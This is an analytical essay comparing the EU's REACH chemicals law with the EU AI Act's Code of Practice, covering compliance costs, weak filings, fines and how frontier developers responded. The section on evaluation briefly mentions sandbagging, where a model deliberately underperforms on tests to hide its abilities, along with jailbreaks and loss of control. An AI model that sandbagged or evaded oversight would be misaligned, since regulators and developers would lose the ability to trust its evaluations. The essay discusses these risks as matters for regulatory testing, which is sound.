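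A market also grew up for help with REACH from testing laboratories, lawyers and consultants. Companies could generally find a consultant, and complained more about price and quality. Small firms found it hard to judge quality because Europe had no common qualification for consultants. Some universities started chemistry master's courses with a REACH specialism, but most of the first to do so later closed them. Companies apparently wanted practical training more than another degree.

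Compliance was harder for small firms. Eighteen per cent of the smallest firms outsourced all their compliance work, against 2.4 per cent of large ones. In a very small company, one chemist may handle both REACH and research, and may also own the business, so time spent on registration files is lost to research. In the 2011 survey, smaller firms were more likely than large ones to report that compliance had taken resources from commercial projects and to call the change permanent.

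Letters of access made this worse because their price usually does not depend on how much a company sells. If a letter costs €50,000, a company selling 1,000 tonnes a year pays €50 for each tonne of one year's sales, while a company selling 20 tonnes pays €2,500. Some small firms said in the survey that larger competitors used the letters to push them out of the market. However, smaller firms were more likely than large ones to get product ideas from the safety information that suppliers now had to pass on.

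The European Commission's 2013 review reports that some firms close to a registration threshold cut their volume, which delayed the cost of registering. The Commission had also learned that foreign companies could get around the first deadline by setting up several legal entities in the EU, each handling less than 1,000 tonnes. A developer could respond in a similar way to an AI law that applies above a certain amount of training compute.

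### Incomplete files

Before a company can sell a substance, ECHA checks only that the registration file is complete in form. It later examines the content of a sample of files. This allowed many companies to submit weak files and keep selling.

Two German bodies, the Environment Agency and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, made the most systematic check of the files. They looked at whether each file contained the required information on certain properties that matter to regulators, such as whether a chemical harms reproduction or water life. The first round took five months and covered 1,932 files from 2010, according to ECHA (2015). Reviewers marked an entry "complex" if they could not reach a verdict, often because the company had given a reason for leaving out the standard test.

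*REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017), the next stage, covered 1,814 files for chemicals that companies make or import in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. EVISA (2018), a European network of analytical chemists, reported that 32 per cent of the chemicals failed to comply, 31 per cent complied and the rest needed more investigation. These chemicals are among the most widely used in Europe, and their makers include some of the companies best able to pay for tests.

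Later rounds examined the reasons companies gave for leaving out tests. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that, on average across the properties it studied, 45 per cent of entries complied, 24 per cent did not, and 31 per cent remained unresolved, so the true failure rate lies between 24 and 55 per cent. The failure rate also varied by subject. In a subset of 500 files, 46 per cent of entries on harm to water life and other wildlife failed, compared with 9 per cent of those on reproduction, according to *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant*, a page by the compliance consultancy CIRS.

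ECHA's own results looked worse. Its director of evaluation, Leena Ylä-Mononen, reported that by the end of 2013 the agency had checked more than 1,000 files from the first deadline and found fault with 69 per cent of them (BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* contains her summary). The agency had mostly picked files that looked doubtful or important, so this figure does not apply to files in general. One shortcoming was enough for a file to fail.

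ECHA responded by making the quality of files one of its four strategic aims. In October 2018 it said that the German findings resembled its own and that most companies corrected their files when ordered to, according to CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018). The law then required ECHA to check only 5 per cent of files, a minimum the Commission raised to 20 per cent in 2020. ECHA planned to check about 30 per cent of all registered substances by 2027, according to *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* by Assent, which sells compliance software.

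Financial incentives help explain the poor files. If a missing study costs €100,000 and the only consequence of being caught is an order to do the study, a company does better to wait, because it may never be checked, and if it is, it only pays later. National authorities can impose penalties, but most cases end when the company supplies the data. By then the company has also paid someone to write a justification for not testing, and this compliance work produces no knowledge about the chemical.

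A law that requires frontier developers to file safety reports could have the same weakness. A developer might explain at length why it did not need to run a difficult evaluation, and a regulator that reads few reports in detail would not find out whether the explanation was sound.

### Looking for substitutes

Registration indirectly led to some research on safer or cheaper chemicals. When a supplier decided that a substance did not earn enough to justify the cost of registering it, customers had to find a substitute. The candidate and authorisation lists put more direct pressure on companies. The table gives the telephone survey's results for both. The last column is the product of the second and fourth.

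| Event | Firms affected | Response | Share of affected firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier withdrew a substance | 16% | Researched an alternative | 50% | 8% |
| Substance went on the candidate list | 30% | Looked for new formulations of existing substances | 30% | 9% |
| Substance went on the candidate list | 30% | Set out to develop a new substance | 9% | 3% |
| Substance went on the authorisation list | 17% | Looked for new formulations of existing substances | 27% | 5% |
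| Substance went on the authorisation list | 17% | Set out to develop a new substance | 15% | 3% |

The first row covers only firms that buy chemicals for use in their own products, so the share of firms that looked for substitutes because of registration costs was similar to the share that did so because of a listing. Most of this work involved searching among existing chemicals. Only about 30 of the 1,076 firms set out to develop a new substance after a candidate listing. Affected firms were more likely to do so once a substance was on the authorisation list and its ban had a date, but this may be because the two lists contain different substances.

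Customers often acted before regulators. In the online survey, 39 per cent of the 242 firms that answered the question said customers had asked them to remove listed substances from their products. The European Commission's 2015 study found that customers frequently reacted to a substance's legal status without comparing its hazards with those of the alternative. Suppliers then offered another chemical from their catalogue that let customers keep their existing equipment. In some cases, such as printing inks, the product was worse.

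Several companies said that a listing had made them speed up a search for substitutes they had already begun, so part of that research would have happened eventually anyway. Others held back because the best substitute might itself be added to the candidate list a few years later. This risk was industry's most common complaint about the list's effect on research.

The pressure did lead to a new product to replace hexabromocyclododecane (HBCDD), a flame retardant in polystyrene insulation. HBCDD breaks down slowly and builds up in animals. The EU put it on the candidate list in 2008 and on the authorisation list in 2011, with a cut-off date of August 2015. Dow Chemical, a large maker of insulation foam, developed a replacement and licensed it to flame-retardant manufacturers. The replacement also contains bromine, but it is a polymer whose molecules are too large to pass easily into living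 cells. In the 2015 study's follow-up, one of the six firms with a real business opportunity had launched flame retardants to replace HBCDD.

REACH was only part of the reason. Dow sold foam in many countries, and governments were also negotiating a worldwide ban on HBCDD. They agreed to the ban in 2013 under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Thirteen European polystyrene producers could not yet get enough of the substitute, so they obtained permission to keep using HBCDD until August 2017.

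Estimates of what REACH costs industry include the cost of registration files but not the cost of developing a new flame retardant, which chemical companies pay for from their ordinary research budgets. The estimates therefore leave out REACH's most useful research, much as pesticide makers' work on predicting toxicity probably wasn't recorded as safety spending.

### Objections and replies

Before the law passed, the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that it would cut GDP by 2.9 per cent and production by 24.7 per cent, and reduce the industry's capacity to innovate. CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee* notes that the study had a restricted remit. Nothing on this scale happened. The European Commission's 2013 review found no evidence of large shifts in imports or exports, and concluded that the industry could generally absorb the costs.

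Industry leaders continued to object to REACH. In 2012 Giorgio Squinzi, the outgoing president of the trade association Cefic, warned ECHA that the law threatened companies' ability to innovate and compete, citing the 63 per cent of surveyed companies that had diverted research resources (Chemical Processing's *Is REACH a threat to innovation*). He also linked Europe's shrinking share of world chemical production to environmental and energy policy and the burden of regulation (Process Engineering's *Euro11bn REACH burdens EU chemical makers*). There was good evidence for his first complaint, but it is doubtful that REACH caused the decline in Europe's share. That share fell from 32 to 21 per cent of world sales between 1999 and 2010, mostly before companies had registered anything, as China and the Middle East expanded.

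The two sides also defined "innovation" differently. Under the official definition, a company that replaces a hazardous chemical with a known, safer one has innovated. Many companies disagreed, because their customers got the same product or a worse one and the company earned no more from it. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU argued in *A private sector view on REACH and competitiveness* (2016) that innovation is more than substitution and that legal uncertainty discourages investment. The Commission had argued in its 2013 review that forced changes can bring benefits that the company does not receive, such as cleaner waste that others can recycle.

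The Commission also pointed out that REACH had removed an older bias against new chemicals. Earlier law had required tests for new substances but not for most existing ones, so a company could avoid testing by sticking with existing substances. Nearly half of the companies in the 2011 survey agreed that this had been a problem, and a third thought that REACH had solved it. By the end of 2011, companies were registering about 477 new substances a year, as many as the Commission had forecast.

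Estimates of the law's benefits are much weaker than those of its costs. A staff paper for the European Commission's 2018 review cites an earlier estimate of up to €50 billion over 25 years, and says that nobody has put a figure on the overall benefits since 2013. *Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021), an evidence review for the German Environment Agency, also found many studies of costs but large gaps in the research on benefits. The benefits are mostly prevented illnesses, which often would have appeared decades later, while each company can count its fees and invoices immediately.

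### The shelved revision

In 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH, partly to improve the files. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the European Union, the revision was also meant to identify hazardous substances better, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten checks on imports. The Commission postponed the revision several times. When officials presented their plans in April 2025, Cefic called them "absurd" (ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision*).

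The Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft on 26 September 2025. National governments still wanted REACH revised, and in October their leaders called for a revision that would make the chemical industry more competitive. Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told ministers that month that she had no timeline for it (Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*). On 27 April 2026 she told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal, because companies needed legal certainty (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026)).

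The Commission now plans to simplify the law through committees of national officials, without a full vote in Parliament. Roswall also promised stricter checks, at the border and in shops, on products that break the rules, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and said companies needed less bureaucracy. Campaigners blamed lobbying for it, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between commissioners and industry, compared with 14 with civil society groups (Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*).

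The Commission has continued to restrict chemicals without the revision. It had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had 6 more in the final stages as of July 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Roswall has said a proposal to restrict PFAS, a large group of long-lasting chemicals found in products from frying pans to firefighting foam, could still come by the end of 2026.

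## What the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to spend on

Like REACH, the EU AI Act of 2024 relies heavily on files that companies write about their own products. It also requires testing, safeguards and protection against theft for the most capable AI models. The Act doesn't set an amount that developers must spend on these duties, so its effect on research budgets depends on what each duty costs and how much room it leaves for developers to comply cheaply.

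### The duties, the Code and the fines

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every company that provides a general-purpose model, nearly all of which involve preparing documents. Each company must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

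Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models.

The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standardisation can conflict with keeping to the state of the art, because a fixed protocol, like the EPA's pesticide tests, gives companies little reason to develop a better one.

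The Act is too general to specify how many tests a developer must run or how good they must be. It therefore lets developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European Commission has requested for use with a particular law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into numbered Measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance another way.

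The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for developers that follow harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that regulators will presume that a developer following the Code complies. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The 2026 version of *Article 56* no longer lets the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU, but the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

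The European Commission's *Article 101* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information or refuses access to its model.

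Zitron (2026) reported on audited documents about OpenAI's finances in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $19.18 billion on research and development. The largest possible fine on that revenue is about $392 million, or 2 per cent of the research and development spending.

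The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. That is less than 1 per cent of its revenue for the first half of 2026, which *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) puts at about $16.3 billion. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a law firm's guide, interprets the rule as covering the whole group's turnover, so a developer that belongs to a large group would face a much higher maximum. For a group with turnover of €400 billion, it would be €12 billion.

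Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, doubts that the fines will deter developers. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he notes that many of them spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as a cost of doing business. That is plausible where compliance would delay a product. OpenAI's monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025, so a delay that lost it a fifth of one month's revenue would cost about as much as the maximum fine of $392 million. But the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and losing the EU market would cost far more than the fine.

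### Evaluation, robustness and interpretability

The table sorts the main duties in the Code's safety and security chapter by what a developer would pay for. The last column is a judgement about the wording, since nobody has published spending figures.

| Duty | Place in the Code | What the money buys | Scope for new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 | Tests and their results | High where existing tests are weak |
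| Model and estimate risks | Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Risk analysis | Moderate |
| Make safeguards withstand attack | Measure 5.1 | Filters, further training, access limits | Moderate |
| Explain the model's internal workings | No duty | Nothing required | Only if useful for another duty |
| Protect the model from theft | Commitment 6 | Security engineering | Low |
| Resource risk management | Measure 8.2 | Staff, money and computing power | Depends on the allocation |
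| Use outside evaluators before release | Appendix 3.5 | Tests by another organisation | Mostly outside the developer |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Measure 3.5 | Access to the model | Mostly outside the developer |
| Report and keep records | Commitments 1, 7, 9 and 10 | Documents | Low |

The evaluation requirement has the most demanding wording. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" tests, and the glossary sets that level above best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best, while the state of the art means the forefront of research and technology. A developer therefore can't comply just by copying its competitors' usual tests, but it doesn't have to invent new ones. If a university group publishes a better test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can adopt it for the cost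 of an engineer's time.

Parts of the duty are harder to buy ready-made. Testers must use open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test. They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. No generally accepted method can rule out sandbagging, so a developer that takes this requirement seriously has to do or fund some research. Samwald and colleagues also require results that hold outside the test environment, unlike those from the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars.

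The duties to model and estimate risks can cost developers a lot or a little. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to work out how a harm could happen and how likely and severe it would be, but they can express the final estimate as a single word, such as "moderate".

The standard for safeguards is lower. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "appropriate", which best practice can sometimes satisfy, and robust enough against jailbreaks and attackers who retrain the model to remove its protections. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The Code's examples range from filtering the model's outputs and limiting access to vetted users to techniques that would guarantee the model's behaviour with high confidence. A developer that can make the risk acceptable with a filter has little reason to fund research on guaranteeing the model's behaviour.

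These duties constrain developers mainly when they decide whether to release a model. A developer must define measurable risk tiers in advance and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold or restrict it if necessary. This works like a performance standard whose level the firm sets, so the tiers could block a release at a cautious developer but rarely do so at a less cautious one.

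No Measure in the Code requires interpretability research. The Code does list a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk, and its examples of safeguards include ways of making a model's written reasoning more transparent. Where appropriate, evaluation teams must also have access to activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it runs. Interpretability researchers need these too. An interpretability team would gain money from the Code only if managers thought the team's methods were a good way to meet some other duty. It could also lose people to the evaluation team.

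Security might cost more than any of this. Developers must plan for attackers including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. But developers already have a commercial reason to stop rivals and criminals from stealing their models, so much of the spending would probably have happened anyway.

### Staff, time and computing power

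Measure 8.2 is the closest the Code comes to regulating a budget. It requires a developer's management to monitor whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum amount or share.

Under Appendix 3.4, members of evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, three years' work in a related field, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. Teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeated tests, as well as engineers to fix faults that would make a model look weaker than it is. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods.

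By a rough calculation, the staffing might cost a developer about $22 million a year, around 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. The Code names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If ten people test for each risk for 20 business days, one round takes 800 working days, or about 3.6 years of one person's work. At $2 million per person per year, including overheads, a round costs about $7 million, and the estimate assumes three rounds a year.

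A developer that skipped the work to save $22 million would expect to lose money if it thought the chance of a $392 million fine was above about 6 per cent. So the fines may be large enough to get developers to test, even if they are too small to make developers delay a valuable product.

The estimate leaves out computing power, which the Code does not quantify, and understates the burden on scarce staff. The 40 testers in the example would work on evaluations for three months of the year. If they all came from a safety research team of 100, the team would lose about 11 per cent of its working time. Many safety researchers would meet the Code's list of qualifications, so evaluations could realistically crowd out safety research even when their cost is trivial.

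Measure 7.3 may eventually provide evidence of such shifts, because developers must describe in each Model Report the access and other resources they gave their own evaluation teams and any outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. Developers have to publish at most a summary of the results and safeguards, and only as far as necessary for dealing with the risks.

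Only the AI Office will therefore have something like a record of developers' spending. The record will be partial, because it covers evaluation but not alignment or interpretability research, and because developers can describe their resources without giving figures. But if the AI Office insisted on comparable figures for people, days and chip-hours, it could track each developer's evaluation effort from one model to the next.

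### Work by outsiders

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff, and to give those evaluators adequate access, time and resources. The first of two exceptions covers a model that is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A new flagship would usually fail this condition.

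The other exception applies when a developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a suitable evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Evaluators need expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets, so a developer might be able to use this exception fairly often while few evaluators qualify.

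The Code does not specify who pays evaluators. They must not depend financially on the developer, a condition meant to prevent conflicts of interest like the one at Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that fabricated toxicology results for its clients. But an evaluator that charges the developer has some financial tie to it, and the Code doesn't specify how large a fee would make the evaluator dependent.

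Developers may not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. This stops a developer from training its model on the test questions. It also means the developer's own researchers may learn only what the evaluators choose to report.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Developers must publish the criteria for choosing applicants, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The developer pays for the computing power, while universities and non-profit organisations pay the researchers. This is probably the duty most likely to lead to published knowledge, but almost none of its cost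 would appear in the developer's accounts.

### Reports and records

Each developer must write a framework describing how it manages risk and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a model, it must complete a Model Report that justifies the decision, gives all relevant evaluation results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also outline the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

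A developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing material has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month. An update must include the results of a new full risk assessment, though the developer need not repeat parts that are still valid. The duty can therefore lead to new testing as well as paperwork. Developers must also keep some technical records for ten years and submit a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

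Most of the spending the Act requires is on compliance work, and little is on safety research. The archive could still be useful to researchers if the AI Office let them use it, but the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets.

### How much was new

A duty can increase spending only if it requires more than developers were already doing. CSET judged in July 2025 that the safety and security chapter went far beyond industry practice. It cited assessments that found most developers had not defined acceptable risk, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with bioterrorism.

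In AI Frontiers, Papadatos found that no company's safety framework covered all four of the Code's named risks. Anthropic's policy had no section on manipulation and did not cover cyberattacks comprehensively, and Meta's omitted loss of control. Companies usually compared test scores with capability thresholds instead of estimating how likely a harm was. Papadatos also counted the routine use of outside evaluators as an advance.

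These comparisons rely on what companies had published, and a developer may run tests that it never writes about. Papadatos also supports the Code, so he had some reason to stress what it adds. Still, the gaps in the published frameworks are easy to check, and they suggest that the Code changes the subjects of safety work more than its volume. A developer that had never tested for manipulation would have to start, which might mean new research or moving people from another topic. The new duties to model and estimate risks mostly require analysts, and a developer could meet them without much work on the models themselves.

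### Would the Code lead to more research?

Samwald and colleagues write in a recital, one of the introductory principles, that the chapter should encourage developers to advance the state of the art in safety. The argument that it will do so depends on five claims:

1. Developers will follow the Code or meet an equivalent standard.
2. The Code requires better methods than the ones they normally use.
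3. Existing methods are not good enough to meet that requirement.
4. Developers will fill the gap by doing research.
5. They would not have done the research without the law.

Most frontier developers have signed the Code, and the Act binds the others too, so they will probably follow the Code or something like it. The AI Frontiers article objects that the rules do not cover models that a developer uses only for its own AI research, where the danger of losing control may be greatest. That gap may be smaller than the article suggests. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) exempts models that a company uses in its own systems for purely internal purposes, but only if they do not pose systemic risk. The Code also requires risk assessment during development, before a model goes on the market. It is less clear whether the rules cover a powerful model that a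 company never releases and uses only outside the EU.

The claim that the Code requires better methods is convincing for evaluation but weaker for safeguards. Developers may also hold back better methods, as with pollution controls, because a major improvement in testing can require them to reassess models already on sale. Outside researchers do not have this problem and could raise the standard, much as the catalyst maker Engelhard did when it testified that carmakers could meet the 1975 emission limits.

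Showing that existing methods are not good enough is harder, because the state of the art by definition already exists. A developer that uses the best available test and describes its weaknesses honestly has arguably complied. The Code's rule on safety margins creates the pressure for research. A developer must leave a larger margin when its tests are unreliable, so a developer with a poor test could have to hold back or restrict a model that a better test would show to be safe. That would give developers a commercial reason to improve their tests, but only if the AI Office checks that the margins are real.

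Even a developer with inadequate methods has alternatives to research. It can restrict access, buy an outside evaluation or, like many companies under REACH, write a long justification for not doing the work. It can also share methods with competitors, which the Code encourages despite the drawbacks raised in the dispute over the American carmakers' joint research. But the Code is more open to new methods than the pesticide and chemical regulators were. The recitals call for recognition of any alternative that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, though they do not oblige the AI Office to accept one.

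The claim that developers would not have done the research without the law has the least evidence. They were already working on evaluations and defences against jailbreaks, partly because business customers want reliable models. The law more plausibly increased spending on research into manipulation, or into the validity of tests that no outsider would otherwise have examined. Model Reports alone can't show whether it did, because the first ones date from after the duties took effect. The AI Office would have to request earlier records for comparison.

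## How frontier developers responded to the EU rules, 2025–2026

Developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have to judge their response to the Act by which companies signed the Code, what those companies published afterwards, and what the office has asked them since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Many European companies had wanted more time. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes a letter of 30 June in which 33 start-up founders and investors called the Code incomplete, and another of 3 July in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause. One of the 46 was Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI. The Commission kept to its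 date, and Mistral signed the Code within a month.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, plus a partial signature from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some companies on its April 2026 list, such as Accexible, were no longer listed. These departures probably matter little for safety, because most companies on the list do not train models powerful enough for the safety and security chapter to apply. The absence of Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI matters more.

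xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the company as calling other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but it must prove that it does so in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, besides the legal certainty that the Commission had promised them.

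Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and release of the most capable models in Europe. The Act still binds Meta, so the company has to design its own way to prove compliance, but it does not have to follow the Code's detailed Measures.

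xAI's choice is a small piece of evidence about cost. It could have signed any of the three chapters and picked the one that demands testing. If that chapter had required a large change in research spending, a company willing to reject the other two would probably have rejected it as well. The copyright rules are a bigger threat, because they can expose a developer to claims over data it has already used. But Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so refusing a safety chapter would have embarrassed xAI more than refusing a copyright chapter. The company may also have expected weak enforcement.

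Some of the Act's supporters agreed that the safety rules required little that was new. Caroli and Uuk, arguing against a delay, wrote that the rules "reflect what many companies already do" and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. Papadatos, who also supports the Code, stressed how far it went beyond the companies' published frameworks. Supporters had a reason to make both arguments, since they needed to show that the rules were easy enough to follow without a delay and demanding enough to be worth having. Both arguments can be true if most of the Code repeated what companies already promised and a few parts required something new.

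For the first year, developers had duties but faced no fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with them informally. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, recalls a very cooperative approach during that time. A developer could postpone expensive work at little risk.

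### What the developers published

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, ten months after the duties began and about nine weeks before the Commission could fine it. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its safety and security practices align with legal requirements in the EU and California. The foundation is still the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, introduced in 2023. OpenAI says that policy includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

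If OpenAI is right, the law did not cause those practices. Any additional spending must then come from areas where the Code required more than the company was already doing, probably including harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under the Preparedness Framework and planned to address it through usage rules and other means. A year later, its new public framework covered all four risks named in the Code, including manipulation. Papadatos had found in 2025 that no company's framework covered all four. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so the EU Code is the likelier reason OpenAI added it back.

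The cost of this change is much less clear. OpenAI's researchers may have built new tests of whether a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour, or revived the persuasion tests that the company ran on earlier models. Or a policy writer may have summarised the existing usage rules under a new heading, which would take a few days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't show which of these happened, because under the Code it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, and any new tests could be in the fuller document.

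OpenAI also described its response in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began. The table shows which of the statement's main items were new.

| Item in OpenAI's statement | When it began | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with published reports on the results | Years before the duties | Nothing new |
| Outside experts who help to test models | Years before the duties | Nothing new |
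| Preparedness Framework | 2023, updated in 2025 | Nothing new |
| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | A new document, which adds manipulation |
| EU Cyber Action Plan | May 2026 | Access to OpenAI's models for European cyber defenders |
| Watermarks in audio as well as images | Under way in July 2026 | A new safeguard, related to a separate code on AI-generated content |

The only new safeguard in the table is the watermark, which helps people recognise AI-generated audio and has little to do with weapons or loss of control. The cyber plan may help defenders, but it is mainly a way of distributing OpenAI's models. OpenAI mentions no new safety team and no budget in the statement. OpenAI had a reason to stress continuity, since a company that already did what the law requires looks responsible and can argue against stricter rules. The statement could therefore understate what changed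 inside the company.

Google DeepMind made a more substantial addition in September 2025, soon after the duties began. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A threshold is useful only if someone tests models against it, so the change probably led to new evaluation work. DeepMind said the change grew out of its own research on manipulation, which it had been publishing before the Code was finished. The timing is consistent with both that explanation and the Code's influence, and both may have played a part.

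Microsoft and xAI had started earlier. Microsoft published a framework in February 2025, months before the final Code, to keep a promise that developers had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. xAI published a draft the same month and a fuller version in August 2025, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. It had already promised the fuller version for the spring, so the August release may not have been a response to the Code. Voluntary promises explain these documents at least as well as the Act does. But developers had known for months what the Act would require when the documents appeared, and may have prepared early, as pesticide companies did before the EPA published its testing rules.

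A company without a framework could get most of one for free. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an editable template in August 2025 whose headings follow the Code. It has sections on risk responsibility, the allocation of appropriate resources and "a healthy risk culture". A developer that adopts it still has to run the tests it describes, but a polished framework is weak evidence of new work because the template makes one easy to write.

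### The AI Office's staff

Reports differ slightly on how many people enforce these rules. The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in the spring of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later put it at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, which supervises the most capable models. She was answering a member of the European Parliament who doubted that the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

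*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article in tportal based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, gives about 145 for the whole office and cites AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate of about 35 for the most powerful models. Departures, vacancies and different ways of counting temporary staff could easily explain the differences between 35, 36 and 37.

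Reports of the office's expansion plans are harder to reconcile. AsiaOne reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, but the existing unit is close to that size, so the figure may refer to the unit itself. Forkast describes a drive to recruit 40 contract staff, including technologists, lawyers and paralegals, which would bring the whole office to about 165.

By any of these counts, the unit is small for the work. The previous section's rough estimate of evaluation costs assumed 40 testers for one round of tests at one developer, about as many as the AI Office has for all developers. The unit cannot repeat most of the developers' tests, so it has to read what they send and choose a few claims to check. This puts it in a similar position to the European Chemicals Agency, whose small samples of registration files let many companies submit weak ones.

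Touzet thinks the work will need more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to reach 160 by 2030. Until then, AI Founders expects enforcement to depend more on complaints than on systematic checks. Recruitment is slow, partly because EU pay scales cannot match industry salaries. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the think-tank researcher Siddhi Pal says that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

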